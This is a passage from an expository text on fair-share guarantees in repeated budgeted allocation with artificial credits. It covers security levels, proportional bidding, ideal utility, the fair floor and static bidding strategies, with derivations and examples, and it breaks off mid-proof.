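# Fair-share guarantees in budgeted allocation: what an agent can secure whatever the others do

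## The setting: credits, fair shares and what an agent can secure

Groups that share a scarce resource often cannot or do not want to pay each other for it. Examples are research labs that share a telescope and teams in a company that share a computing cluster. Budgeted allocation is a way of deciding who gets the resource in such cases. Each participant receives a budget of credits, an artificial currency with no value outside the process or after it ends, and spends them on the occasions that matter most to her. The question is how much one participant can be sure of getting with her budget if she knows nothing about the others and they may all be working against her.

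Mirage, a system at Intel Research, worked roughly this way. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes its hourly auctions, in which users bid virtual currency for time on 148 wireless sensor nodes. In about four months, 11 research projects obtained 312,148 node-hours. Outside users started with 1,000 units of currency each and two internal users with 2,000. Among the most active users, bids per node-hour ranged over more than four orders of magnitude. That range is a good reason to use an auction, because a fixed rota would not have given a project more time when it had a conference deadline.

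Asking people how much they need the resource does not work. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* that in a single allocation without payments, everyone can report as high a value as they like without giving anything up, so the reports carry almost no information. Repeating the allocation with a budget of credits changes this, because an agent who spends credits today has fewer tomorrow.

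### Shares, values and the security level

An agent's fair share, α, is the fraction of the resource and of all credits that the organisers assign to her in advance. The shares sum to 1. With n equally important agents, each share is 1/n, but the results below also hold for unequal shares. The theory takes the shares as given.

Only the agent knows what an item is worth to her. Her utility is the total value of the items she receives, and leftover credits add nothing to it. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* that without money, there is no common unit for comparing one agent's values with another's. A guarantee therefore has to compare what an agent gets with something computed from her own values.

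Her security level is the highest expected utility she can ensure against every joint strategy of the others. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, writes it as

sup over her strategies σ of [ inf over the others' joint strategies τ of E[U(σ, τ)] ],

where U is her utility and the others may share information and coordinate their bids. The order matters. She commits to a strategy (which may include random choices), and the others then pick the worst reply. One can picture them as a single combined opponent who holds all the credits that are not hers and wants only to reduce her utility.

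This picture is very pessimistic, since real competitors want the resource for themselves and would seldom spend their budgets just to hurt somebody. But a bound that holds against the combined opponent also holds against competitors who are selfish, confused or still learning, so the agent does not have to work out which kind she faces. The record of Mirage suggests that she would often guess wrong. Ng and colleagues found that users tried hardest to game the auction just before deadlines, when the resource mattered most. In one case, a bidder had offered 1,590 units for 97 nodes for 32 hours. A rival split a request for the same number of nodes into three bids. The first, 130 units for 40 nodes for four hours, won because it offered more per node-hour, and it left too few nodes for the 97-node bid. The other two then won the remaining 57 nodes for 6 units in total, since everyone else was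 asking for all 97.

There is also a technical reason. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If our agent loses, the others together pay exactly their highest bid, so, as Csóka observes, merging them into one player changes neither the winner nor the credits they have left. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the next-highest bid, lacks this property. Two opponents who both outbid the agent raise the price for each other, which a single combined opponent would avoid.

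### The simplest guarantee: bidding in proportion to value

The simplest case has no rounds and no indivisible items. *The Proportional-share Allocation Market for Computational Resources*, by Feldman, Lai and Zhang, studies a market in which users divide their budgets among several machines, and each user receives a fraction of each machine equal to her bid divided by the sum of all bids on it. The rule derives from the "trading post" game of Shapley and Shubik, and several computing systems have used it.

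Scale the credits so that they total 1. The agent holds α and the others hold 1 − α. Scale her values too, so that v_j is the value to her of the whole of resource j and the v_j sum to 1. Her utility is linear: half of a resource is worth half its value. Let her bid αv_j on resource j, which uses up her budget exactly, and let y_j be the total that the others bid there. Her utility is

Σ v_j · αv_j / (αv_j + y_j) = Σ v_j · f(y_j / v_j), where f(x) = α / (α + x).

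(Resources with v_j = 0 drop out. She bids nothing on them, and whatever the others spend there cannot hurt her.) The function f is convex: it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Jensen's inequality says that a weighted average of a convex function is at least the function of the weighted average. The weights here are the v_j, and the weighted average of y_j / v_j is just the sum of the y_j, at most 1 − α. Since f is decreasing,

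Σ v_j · f(y_j / v_j) ≥ f(1 − α) = α / (α + 1 − α) = α.

So the agent gets at least a fraction α of her total value, whatever the others do. Opponents who put more credits on one resource gain less from each additional credit there and leave her a larger share of the other resources.

She cannot secure more than α. If the others bid (1 − α)v_j on each resource, her proportional bids win exactly a fraction α of every resource, and no other division of her budget does better. If she bids t_j·v_j, her utility is the weighted average of t_j / (t_j + 1 − α). This expression is concave in t_j, so the same inequality now applies in the opposite direction and caps her utility at α. Her security level in this market is therefore exactly α.

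Suppose an agent has a quarter of the credits, values two machines at 0.8 and 0.2, and bids 0.2 and 0.05 on them. If her opponents put all their 0.75 on the first machine, she gets about 21% of it and all of the second, worth 0.37 to her in total. If they split their credits evenly, her total is about 0.30. It falls to 0.25 only if they bid 0.6 and 0.15, in exact proportion to her values.

Feldman and colleagues reach the same guarantee for users with equal budgets through a different strategy. A user looks at the others' current bids and splits her own budget across the machines in the same proportions, which gives her an equal share of every machine. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) contains a similar "safe" strategy for unequal budgets. It secures a fraction of each good rather than only of total value, but the agent has to see the other bids before placing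 hers, which she does not need to do when bidding αv_j.

The combined opponent in this derivation has to match the agent's own tastes to limit what she gets, so competitors with different tastes usually leave her more. Gagushin, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2025) prove in *On the Existence of Fair Allocations for Goods and Chores* that when n agents with equal budgets all bid in proportion to value, each receives (1/n)(1 + χ²) of her total value. Here χ² is the chi-squared distance between her values v_j and the average values S_j of all the agents, the sum of (v_j − S_j)² / S_j. For two agents with values (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), χ² is 0.36, so each gets 0.68 instead of 0.5.

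### One indivisible item per round

Most of the literature works with a harder model. There are T rounds, and in each round one item that nobody can split, such as a night on the telescope. At the start of a round each agent learns her own value for that round's item, a random draw from her value distribution D. Draws are independent across agents and across rounds. An agent with fair share α starts with αT credits, so there is one credit in the system per round. In the basic version the agents then bid, the highest bidder gets the item, and her bid disappears from her budget. Nobody receives the spent credits. (Mirage, by contrast, paid them back out to all accounts.)

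The agent's problem is now harder because she no longer sees the whole list of values before dividing her budget, and a bid that falls slightly short wins nothing. Proportional bidding fails. Suppose her value is the same in every round and α is one quarter. She then bids 0.25 each time, and the others, with 0.75 per round to spend, can outbid her in every round.

She can restore the guarantee with a cruder strategy, which is to bid one full credit in every round, whatever her value, until her credits run out. The others have (1 − α)T credits and must spend at least one in each round she loses while still bidding, so she loses at most (1 − α)T such rounds. If she still has credits at the end, she has therefore won at least αT rounds. If she runs out, she has already won αT rounds. Rounding aside, she wins at least a fraction α of the rounds in both cases.

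Her bids also reveal nothing about her values, and the others cannot tell which rounds she values more, so an item she wins is worth her average value in expectation. She secures α times the expected total value of all T items, the same fraction as in the divisible market. This last step relies on independence, because if the others could predict which rounds she cared about, they could save their credits for those.

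The strategy is wasteful because she pays as much for a round she hardly cares about as for one she badly needs. An agent who knows her own distribution D should be able to secure more by being selective, and most work on this model is about how much more.

### Where the model came from

The idea of rationing what people can claim is older than the model. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) considers many independent copies of one collective decision. In its voting example, two people make a series of choices between two options, and each person's preference on a given choice is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A single vote cannot show who feels strongly. But if each person must report each of the four values on exactly a quarter of the choices, someone who exaggerates on one choice has to understate their preference on another.

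Jackson and Sonnenschein already use the idea of a strategy that "secures" a utility level against anything the others do. They show that an agent who is as truthful as the ration allows secures nearly the target utility per decision, with a shortfall on the order of 1/√K for K linked decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a definition in the article by loosening a bound, and the theorem still holds. Whoever runs the process has to know every agent's distribution of preferences to set the rations. With three or more agents, the rules must also test the announcements for signs of coordination and replace suspicious ones with random ones.

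Repeated allocation of a single item came next. Csóka names as a direct precursor a 2009 paper by Guo, Conitzer and Reeves that replaced money with artificial payments, while Lin and colleagues credit the model to a 2010 paper by Guo and Conitzer. Work in this period aimed for efficiency. According to Blanchard and Jaillet, the 2009 mechanism achieves at least 75% of the best possible total welfare if the agents are patient enough. *Near Efficient Allocation Using Artificial Currency* (2016) made both the loss of efficiency and the gain from untruthful bidding vanish, using a repeated auction in which every bidder pays. But Lin and colleagues note that these approaches assumed full knowledge of the value distributions and gave an agent no guarantee if the others departed from equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

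Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019) began the turn to guarantees against arbitrary behaviour with *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*. They gave agents credits to bid in ordinary first-price auctions and showed that, whatever strategies the others use, an agent can secure half of her ideal utility, less an error that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Her ideal utility is what she would get with no competitors if she could take only her fair share of the rounds. She needs to know nothing about the other participants to secure this guarantee.

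### What equilibria inherit

Because of such guarantees, every equilibrium gives each agent at least her security level. If an agent received less, she could switch to a strategy that secures more than she is getting, whatever the others do. The switch would raise her utility, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. Csóka adds the approximate version: if no agent can gain more than δ by deviating, none is more than δ below her security level.

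An agent can get more in equilibrium than she can secure. In the example with values (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the analysis of Feldman and colleagues implies that proportional bidding is the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent 0.68, compared with a security level of 0.5. Securing strategies also need not form an equilibrium when everyone uses them, since an agent who sees that the others are not trying to minimize her payoff may do better with a less defensive strategy.

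An equilibrium does not always exist. Feldman and colleagues give a case with two users and two machines in which the first user wants only machine 1 and the second wants both equally. The second user must bid something on machine 2 to claim it, but any positive bid is more than she needs, so she can always do better by lowering it. Allowing random bids does not create an equilibrium either. With equal budgets, each user can still secure half of her total value by bidding on each machine in proportion to its value to her.

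## Turning a share into a utility target: ideal utility and the fair floor

An agent who bids one credit in every round secures her share of the rounds, but she can't choose which ones she gets. Suppose ten labs share a telescope equally, and one studies events visible on about one night in ten. If it gets a random tenth of all nights, only a tenth of those are useful to it, or one night in a hundred overall. A lab that can work on any night gets ten times as many useful nights from the same share. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023) raise this objection to rotas and random allocation in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*. Both methods are fair, but they may give an agent the resource when she doesn't need it.

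A guarantee therefore needs a target stated in utility. The target can depend on the agent's share α and her value distribution D, but it should not depend on the other agents, because she does not know their values and has no common unit for comparing them with her own. It should also scale with her values, so that doubling them all doubles the target. The proportional level, ideal utility and the fair floor all meet these conditions.

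### Three ways to use the same share

It is easiest to compare the three targets by rank. A draw has rank u if a fraction u of the agent's draws fall below it, and her quantile function Q turns the rank back into a value, Q(u). Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever D looks like. (If a single value has positive probability, a draw of that value gets a random rank from the range that the value covers. For the lab that can use one night in ten, a usable night gets a random rank between 0.9 and 1.)

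Let w(u) be the probability that the agent gets the item when her draw has rank u. She gets it in a fraction ∫ w(u) du of rounds, and her expected utility per round is ∫ Q(u)·w(u) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first integral equals α in all three targets, which differ only in how w spreads her wins over the ranks.

The proportional level is αE[V], where V is her value, and it corresponds to w(u) = α at every rank. She gets this much from a lottery or from bidding one credit in every round.

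Ideal utility is the opposite extreme: w is 1 for the top α of ranks and 0 for the rest, so she gets exactly her favourite rounds. It is the largest value of E[V·ρ(V)] over all rules ρ that give her the item with probability ρ(V) when her value is V, subject to E[ρ(V)] ≤ α. This works out as

ideal utility = ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

Gorokh and colleagues took the idea from the literature on bargaining.

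The fair floor lies in between. It has w(u) = u^(1/α − 1), so that

φ(α, D) = ∫ Q(u) · u^(1/α − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

An agent with a share of 0.1 then gets the item with probability 0.91 when her rank is 0.99, 0.39 when it is 0.9, and 0.002 when it is 0.5. The exponent comes from the weighted-rank rule for sharing one item among competing agents.

For a share of 0.1, the three targets per round are as follows.

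| Value of the item to the agent | Proportional level | Ideal utility | Fair floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.0909 |
| 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0651 |

The telescope lab is in the last row, where the choice of target matters most. If the agent's value never changes, it does not matter which rounds she gets, so the targets are the same.

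Dividing a target by α gives the average value of a round she wins. For a share of 0.1, this is the average of all her draws under the proportional level, the average of her top tenth of draws under ideal utility, and the expected best of ten draws under the fair floor. The fair floor is never below the proportional level, because it shifts her wins towards higher-value rounds, and never above ideal utility, which places all her wins in her highest-value rounds.

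Ideal utility and the fair floor are both concave in α, so each further increase in share adds no more than an equal increase before it. Fikioris and colleagues explain why this holds for ideal utility. Raising the share slightly from α adds rounds that are worth Q(1 − α) to the agent, and this value falls as α grows because she has already taken the better rounds. Csóka proves that the fair floor is also concave. Doubling the telescope lab's share from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its fair floor only from 0.0651 to 0.0819 and does not raise its ideal utility.

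### Why ideal utility cannot be promised to everyone

Suppose n agents have equal shares, and each independently values the item at 1 with probability 1/n and at 0 otherwise. Each agent wants the item exactly as often as her share allows, so her ideal utility is 1/n per round, and the ideal utilities sum to 1. But nobody wants the item in a fraction (1 − 1/n)^n of rounds, so the total utility per round is at most 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n under any allocation. This is also the largest fraction of ideal utility that all n agents can have at once. It is 0.75 for two agents and 0.651 for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 as n grows.

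The argument only counts rounds, so better bidding rules or better information cannot get around it. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, point out that it holds even if whoever allocates the items knows every value before the first round. They also extend it to unequal shares. If each agent j wants the item with probability α_j, the common fraction is at most

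1 − (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)···(1 − α_n).

Since 1 − α_j is at most e^(−α_j) and the shares sum to 1, the product is at most 1/e. So this cap is always at least 1 − 1/e, and it is close to that bound only when all the shares are small.

The cap is also attainable, at least among honest agents. Suppose every agent asks for the item exactly when her value is in the top α_j of her distribution. With two agents, Lin and colleagues give the item to the first with probability 1 − α_1 if both ask. If the shares are 0.1 and 0.9, the small agent wins 90% of the contested rounds. The large agent stays out a tenth of the time, so the small agent's chance of winning when she asks is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The large agent's chance when she asks is also 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Favouring the small agent this strongly reduces the large agent's chance of winning only slightly, because most of the large agent's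 requests are uncontested.

For more agents, the proof relies on Border's theorem, a result from auction theory about which winning chances are possible. Let p_i be agent i's chance of winning when she asks. The probability that the item goes to a member of a given group is the sum of p_i·α_i over the group, and this cannot exceed the probability that at least one member asks. By Border's theorem, if this condition holds for every group, with equality for the group of all agents, then some way of settling the contests produces exactly these chances. If all the p_i are equal, the condition is tightest for the group of all agents, because the chance that somebody in a group asks, divided by the group's total share, falls as the group grows. The common chance then equals the cap.

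So 1 − 1/e is the largest fraction of ideal utility that one could promise to every agent in every group. It is a worst-case figure, and Fikioris and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. The counting example requires agents who want the item exactly as often as their shares allow. The same paper shows that an agent with on-off needs can secure nearly all of her ideal utility if she wants the item much more or much less often than her share allows.

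### The weighted-rank rule

To find the fair floor, one starts with an allocation that is always possible and works out what it gives each agent.

Giving each item to the agent who values it most would not be a fair starting point, even if values had a common unit. *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations* (2021) explains that in one-time division, if one agent tends to value most items more than another does, maximising total value gives the first agent most of the items. Using ranks avoids this problem because every agent's ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, so no agent has high ranks more often than another. With equal shares, each item can go to the agent with the highest rank for it.

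To adjust for unequal shares, the weighted-rank rule gives the item to the agent with the largest score R_i^(1/α_i), where R_i is the rank of agent i's draw in the current round and α_i is her share. An agent with a share of one half squares her rank, and an agent with a share of one quarter raises hers to the fourth power. If the first has rank 0.8, her score is 0.64. The second beats her with rank 0.9, which gives 0.656, but not with rank 0.89, which gives 0.627.

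The power makes a share work like a number of lottery tickets. The probability that an agent's score is at most x is x^α. If three agents with shares of 1/10 each and independent ranks replace one agent with a share of 3/10, the probability that all three score at most x is (x^0.1)³ = x^0.3, the same as for the single agent. The other agents therefore face the same competition from three small agents as from one large one.

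To find agent i's winning probability, suppose that her rank is r. She beats agent j if R_j^(1/α_j) < r^(1/α_i), or in other words if R_j < r^(α_j/α_i). Since R_j is uniform, this happens with probability r^(α_j/α_i). The ranks are independent, so her chance of beating everybody is the product of these terms over all the others. The exponents add up to (1 − α_i)/α_i, which gives

P(i wins | R_i = r) = r^(1/α_i − 1).

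This chance is the weight w(u) in the fair floor. Integrating it over all ranks gives α_i, so each agent wins exactly her fair share of the rounds. Integrating it against her values gives φ(α_i, D_i), so the same rule gives every agent her fair floor at the same time, whatever the shares and distributions. The chance depends only on her own rank and share, not on how many other agents there are or how they divide the remaining share.

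With n equal shares, the weight is u^(n − 1). Multiplied by n, this is the probability density of the highest of n uniform ranks, and the highest rank belongs to the highest value. Hence

φ(1/n, D) = (1/n) · E[highest of n independent draws from D].

For values uniform on [0, 1] and n = 10, the expected highest draw is 10/11, and a tenth of it is the 0.0909 in the table. If all n agents have the same distribution, giving each item to whoever values it most produces the largest possible total, and the fair floor is 1/n of that total. Csóka gives this as one reason for calling it fair. It is a floor because an agent who adjusts her bids to her remaining budget can secure it on her own in a repeated first-price auction, up to a vanishing per-round error.

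The derivation needs the agents' values to be independent. If all ten labs wanted the telescope on the same nights, one night in ten, the total utility available would be 0.1 per night. An equal split would give each lab 0.01, which is only the proportional level. Targets that must hold even when all agents want the same things, like the AnyPrice share used in one-time division, are much lower for this reason. In their work on competitive subsidies, Lin and colleagues consider an agent who wants a fraction 1/n of the items. She may get only about 1/n of the items she wants if everybody wants the same ones, but about 63% of them if the agents' wishes are independent.

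### How far the fair floor falls short of ideal utility

In the table, the fair floor is 100%, 96% and 65% of ideal utility. No distribution gives a lower ratio than the last one for a share of 0.1. In general,

φ(α, D) ≥ [1 − (1 − α)^(1/α)] × ideal utility.

The proof splits Q into step functions. For each threshold t ≥ 0, the step function is 1 at the ranks where Q(u) > t and 0 at all other ranks. Integrating these functions over t gives back Q(u). Each step function is the quantile function of an agent who values the item at 1 with some probability p and otherwise at 0. For a fixed share, both ideal utility and the fair floor are integrals of Q against a fixed weight, so each target for D is the integral over t of its values for the step functions. If the inequality holds for every step function, it therefore holds for D.

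For a slice with probability p, ideal utility is the smaller of p and α, and the fair floor is α(1 − (1 − p)^(1/α)). There are two cases:

- If p is at least α, the ratio of fair floor to ideal utility is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/α), which rises with p.
- If p is at most α, the ratio is α(1 − (1 − p)^(1/α)) / p. The numerator is concave in p and starts from 0, so the ratio falls as p rises.

Either way, the ratio is lowest at p = α, where it equals the bracket in the inequality. So the fair floor is furthest below ideal utility for the agents in the counting argument, who want the item exactly as often as their shares allow.

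Because 1 − α is less than e^(−α), the term (1 − α)^(1/α) is less than 1/e. The fair floor is therefore always more than 1 − 1/e of ideal utility. It is at least 0.75 of ideal utility for a share of one half, 0.651 for one tenth and 0.634 for one hundredth. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2026) uses the limiting form of this inequality and the same reduction to on-off values to compare the fair floor with the best a group could achieve.

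Guaranteeing every agent her fair floor therefore also guarantees her 1 − 1/e of her ideal utility, and often much more. For a particular group, however, a common fraction of ideal utility can be better for some members. If the earlier two agents with shares 0.1 and 0.9 each want the item exactly as often as their shares allow, both can get 91% of their ideal utility, while their fair floors are 65% and 92% of it. The small agent's floor is so much lower because it doesn't depend on who the other agents are. It has to be the same as it would be among ten agents like her, where nobody can be guaranteed more than 65%.

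### No target improves on the fair floor everywhere

When each agent's target depends only on its own share and distribution, the targets must be jointly achievable in every possible group. Csóka calls a target function f(α, D) universally feasible if, for every set of shares and distributions, some allocation has a total expected utility of at least the sum of the targets f(α_i, D_i).

If the target scales with the agent's values, the condition on totals holds exactly when some (possibly random) allocation rule gives each agent her own target, so the condition is meaningful even though the utilities being added have no common unit. Suppose no such rule existed. By a separating-hyperplane argument, there would then be non-negative weights, one for each agent, for which the weighted sum of utilities under every rule is less than the weighted sum of targets. Multiplying each agent's values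 by her weight would produce another group whose targets cannot be met even in total, which contradicts universal feasibility because it must hold for that group too.

The proportional level is universally feasible because a lottery achieves it, and the weighted-rank rule shows that the fair floor is too. Ideal utility is not universally feasible. Csóka proves that no universally feasible target is at least as high as the fair floor for every share and distribution and higher for some. The proof assumes that such a target f exists and shows that it must equal the fair floor φ everywhere.

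Suppose n agents have equal shares 1/n and the same distribution D. The most they can get in total is the expected highest of their n values, which is n·φ(1/n, D). Each agent has the same target, f(1/n, D), so that target cannot exceed φ(1/n, D).

A share of the form k/n can be handled by splitting one agent into k smaller ones. Let D[k] be the distribution with quantile function Q(u^k), so that the highest of k independent draws from D[k] is distributed like one draw from D. Start with n agents who have shares 1/n and distribution D[k], and merge k of them into a single agent with share k/n and distribution D. The highest value in the group has the same distribution as before, so the largest possible total is still n·φ(1/n, D[k]). By the result for equal shares, each of the n − k agents who did not merge has a target of φ(1/n, D[k]). That leaves at most k·φ(1/n, D[k]) for the merged agent,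 which equals φ(k/n, D) by the substitution s = u^k in the integral.

For example, when k = 2, n = 4 and D is uniform on [0, 1], D[2] is the distribution of the square of a uniform draw, and the larger of two such squares is again uniform. Four agents with shares of one quarter and squared-uniform values can get 2/3 in total, or 1/6 each. An agent with a share of one half and uniform values can therefore claim 2/6 = 1/3, which is her fair floor.

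*All other shares.* Suppose f exceeded φ at an irrational share α. Since φ is continuous in the share, there is a fraction k/n slightly above α at which φ is still below f(α, D). Add an agent who never values the item at all and give her the small remaining share, k/n − α. She adds nothing to the total, and the same count as before gives a contradiction. (A share of zero needs a short argument of its own.)

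The theorem does not rule out targets that are higher than the fair floor for some agents and lower for others. But Csóka also states a stronger result: if a universally feasible target exceeds the fair floor anywhere, it must fall short of the optimum in some case where all agents have equal shares and the same distribution. This limits the appeal of such targets, because an equal part of the best total is hard to dispute in a symmetric case. The result is also specific to one item per round. If ℓ items are available in each round and no agent can take more than one, it would be natural to treat a share of α like a share of ℓα, but Csóka leaves open whether φ(ℓα, D), with ℓα capped at 1, is universally feasible.

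The theorem still allows every agent in a particular group to get more than her fair floor. Csóka gives an example with three agents who have equal shares. The first agent's values are uniform on [2, 14], the second's are uniform on [5, 11], and the third always values the item at 8. Their fair floors are about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, which add up to 9.5, while the largest possible total is about 9.94. Their ideal utilities are 4, 3.33 and 2.67, which add up to 10, slightly more than any allocation can deliver. If the item goes to whichever agent has the highest value after the first agent's values are multiplied by 0.84 and the second's by 0.96, they get about 3.79, 3.26 and 2.79. All three are above their floors, and the third is also above her ideal utility, because this rule does not limit her to a third of the rounds. However, no allocation can give every member of a group more than 1.283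 times her fair floor.

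## Bids that ignore the remaining budget: from half to 0.59 of ideal utility

In a static strategy, the agent uses the same bidding rule in every round, regardless of how many credits she has left, until they run out. A strategy is λ-robust if it secures at least a fraction λ of the agent's ideal utility whatever the others do. For an agent with a small share, the best static strategy has a λ between 0.586 and 0.6.

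### The auction and the combined opponent

Most of this work uses the repeated first-price auction in credits that Gorokh and colleagues studied. An agent cannot bid more credits than she has left. Ties can go either way, so a cautious agent assumes that she loses them. The auctioneer needs to know the agents' shares but not their values.

The agent again faces one combined opponent. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives this opponent the sum of the others' budgets and the highest of their bids. Suppose the agent bids 1, and two others with 300 credits each bid 3 and 4. The bidder of 4 wins and pays 4, leaving the two with 596 credits between them. A single opponent with 600 credits who bids 4 also wins and has 596 left. If the agent bids 5 instead, she wins and pays 5 in both cases. The single opponent can therefore match what the group does in every round, so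 a guarantee against this opponent holds against every group.

The group cannot copy everything the single opponent does, because neither member can bid more than 300. This makes little difference in a long process, where the bids that matter are only a few credits, much smaller than the budgets.

Under second-price payment, merging the rivals into one opponent is not exact, because separate rivals raise the price for each other, as Csóka pointed out. In the example, the rival who bid 4 would pay 3, whereas a single opponent who bid 4 would pay only 1. A guarantee against the combined opponent remains valid because merging only makes the opposition stronger, but it may understate what the agent gets against rivals who don't coordinate.

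Second-price auctions can have robust guarantees too. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent who values all wins equally. She raises her bid after paying less than her average budget per round and lowers it after paying more. The combined opponent can predict her bid and does best to match it exactly, either to win at the lowest possible price or to make her pay as much as possible. First-price and second-price auctions then charge the same price, and in both she wins at least αT − 3√T rounds.

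With one opponent instead of many, the agent's problem is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The game is still very complicated because each side can base every bid on everything that has happened so far. Static strategies allow progress without solving the full game.

### Reducing every distribution to the worst case

The agent's values can be simplified as well. Lin and colleagues show that it is enough to find a good strategy for an agent who values the item at 1 with probability α and at 0 otherwise. An example is the telescope lab that can use one night in ten and has a share of one tenth.

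An agent with any other distribution D can also use a strategy that is λ-robust for this on-off agent. In rounds where her value is in the top α of D, which we call her wanted rounds, she does what the on-off agent would do with a value of 1, and otherwise what the on-off agent would do with a value of 0. If D puts positive probability on the cutoff value, she decides at random whether a round with that value is wanted, so that each round is wanted with probability α.

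There are αT wanted rounds on average, and the strategy wins at least λαT of them in expectation. The others can only respond to her bids, which depend only on whether a round is wanted, so they cannot take the best wanted rounds and leave her the rest. Each win is therefore worth, in expectation, her average value over all wanted rounds, which is her ideal utility per round divided by α. Multiplying the expected number of wins by this value and dividing by T shows that her expected utility per round is at least λ times her ideal utility.

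This reasoning works for any allocation rule, so no distribution is harder than the on-off one when the benchmark is a fraction of ideal utility. But an agent with a different distribution may lose a lot by acting like an on-off agent. If her value never changes, she would bid in a random fraction α of the rounds and might secure only λ of her ideal utility, although bidding one credit in every round would secure all of it. With values uniform on [0, 1] and a share of 0.1, half of ideal utility is 0.0475 per round, slightly less than the 0.05 she gets by bidding one credit in every round. Guarantees of a fraction of ideal utility are most useful to agents whose needs are rare and urgent.

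### A fixed bid of two credits

An agent can secure the one-half guarantee that Gorokh and colleagues found by bidding 2 credits in every wanted round until her credits run out, and nothing in the other rounds. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) gives a short proof, developed for an auction with minimum prices on longer uses.

A round is blocked if the opponents bid at least 2 in it. They win every blocked round, whether or not the agent bids, so each one costs them at least 2 credits. Since they have (1 − α)T credits, they can block at most (1 − α)T/2 rounds. They must decide whether to block a round before they know whether the agent wants it, and her past bids do not help them because her values are independent across rounds. She therefore wants about a fraction α of the unblocked rounds.

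There are now two cases:

- If her credits last, she wins every wanted round that the opponents do not block. That is at least about α(T − (1 − α)T/2) = αT(1 + α)/2 rounds, more than half of her αT wanted rounds.
- If her credits run out, she has spent αT credits at 2 per win, so she has won αT/2 rounds, apart from rounding.

The "about" needs justification because the opponents can choose which rounds to block based on what has happened so far. Banerjee and colleagues keep a running count of the unblocked wanted rounds and subtract α times the number of unblocked rounds. When each use lasts one round, the expected change in this difference is zero in every round, whatever the opponents do. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result for such processes, then implies that the difference is very unlikely to move much further from zero than the order of √T, so the error per round vanishes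 as T grows.

For the telescope lab, take T = 1000 nights and α = 0.1. The lab has 100 credits and wants about 100 nights. The others have 900 credits, enough to block 450 nights, of which about 45 are nights the lab wants. It could win the other 55 but can only pay for 50. One credit every night would also have secured 100 nights, but only about ten of them would have been useful. (These are expected numbers. The number of wanted nights itself has a standard deviation of about 9.5, which is not small over 1000 nights.)

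In the example, the lab runs out of credits while there are still nights it could win, which suggests that 2 is slightly too high. With a fixed bid of r, the agent can pay for a fraction 1/r of her wanted rounds, and the opponents can block (1 − α)T/r rounds. She therefore secures the smaller of

1/r and 1 − (1 − α)/r

as a fraction of her ideal utility. The first falls with r and the second rises, and they are equal at r = 2 − α. With a share of 0.1 the best fixed bid is 1.9, which secures about 52.6%.

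No fixed bid does better than this. The first limit always applies, because she cannot win more rounds than she can pay for. The opponents can enforce the second by bidding slightly more than r in every round until they run out of credits. Whatever r is, at least one of the two limits is at most 1/(2 − α). As the share shrinks, this bound approaches one half and the best fixed bid approaches 2.

### A random bid

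With a fixed bid, the opponents know exactly how much they need to bid to beat it, and the agent pays the full 2 credits even when nobody else wants the item. Lin and colleagues deal with both problems by making the bid random. In each round when she wants the item, the agent draws her bid uniformly between 0 and B = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. This secures a fraction 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 of her ideal utility, the first improvement on one half for this auction.

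To see why a uniform bid is a good choice, suppose that α is small and that the opponents bid the same amount x ≥ 1 in every round. They have about T credits and pay x in nearly every round, since the agent seldom bids, so they run out after about T/x rounds. Let F(x) be the probability that her bid is below x. Until the opponents run out, she wins a wanted round with probability 1 − F(x), and afterwards she wins all of them. If her own credits last, she wins a fraction

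(1/x)(1 − F(x)) + (1 − 1/x) = 1 − F(x)/x

of her wanted rounds. The opponents want F(x)/x to be as large as possible, because it measures how much blocking they get for a credit. With a uniform bid, F(x) = x/B for every x up to B, so the ratio is always 1/B. Bidding twice as much doubles their chance of beating her and also doubles the cost. A fixed bid of 2 has no such property, because a bid of 1.9 never blocks it and a bid of 2.01 always does.

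The full guarantee must also cover opponents who change their bids over time. Let x_t be their bid in round t. They pay it in every round the agent does not want, which is a fraction 1 − α of rounds, and they can't tell in advance which rounds these are. Since they have (1 − α)T credits, their bids x_t can add up to at most about T while the agent is still bidding. The two cases are then the same as for a fixed bid.

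If her credits last, she loses a wanted round t with probability at most x_t/B. The expected number of wanted rounds she loses is α times the sum of these probabilities, which is at most αT/B. She therefore wins, in expectation, at least a fraction 1 − 1/B = 2 − √2 of her wanted rounds.

*Her credits run out.* If the opponents bid x ≤ B in a wanted round, she wins with probability w = 1 − x/B. Her average bid when she wins is (x + B)/2, so her expected payment in that round is p = (B² − x²)/(2B). For B = 1 + √2, a little algebra shows that, up to rounding,

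w ≥ 0.707p − 0.121x,

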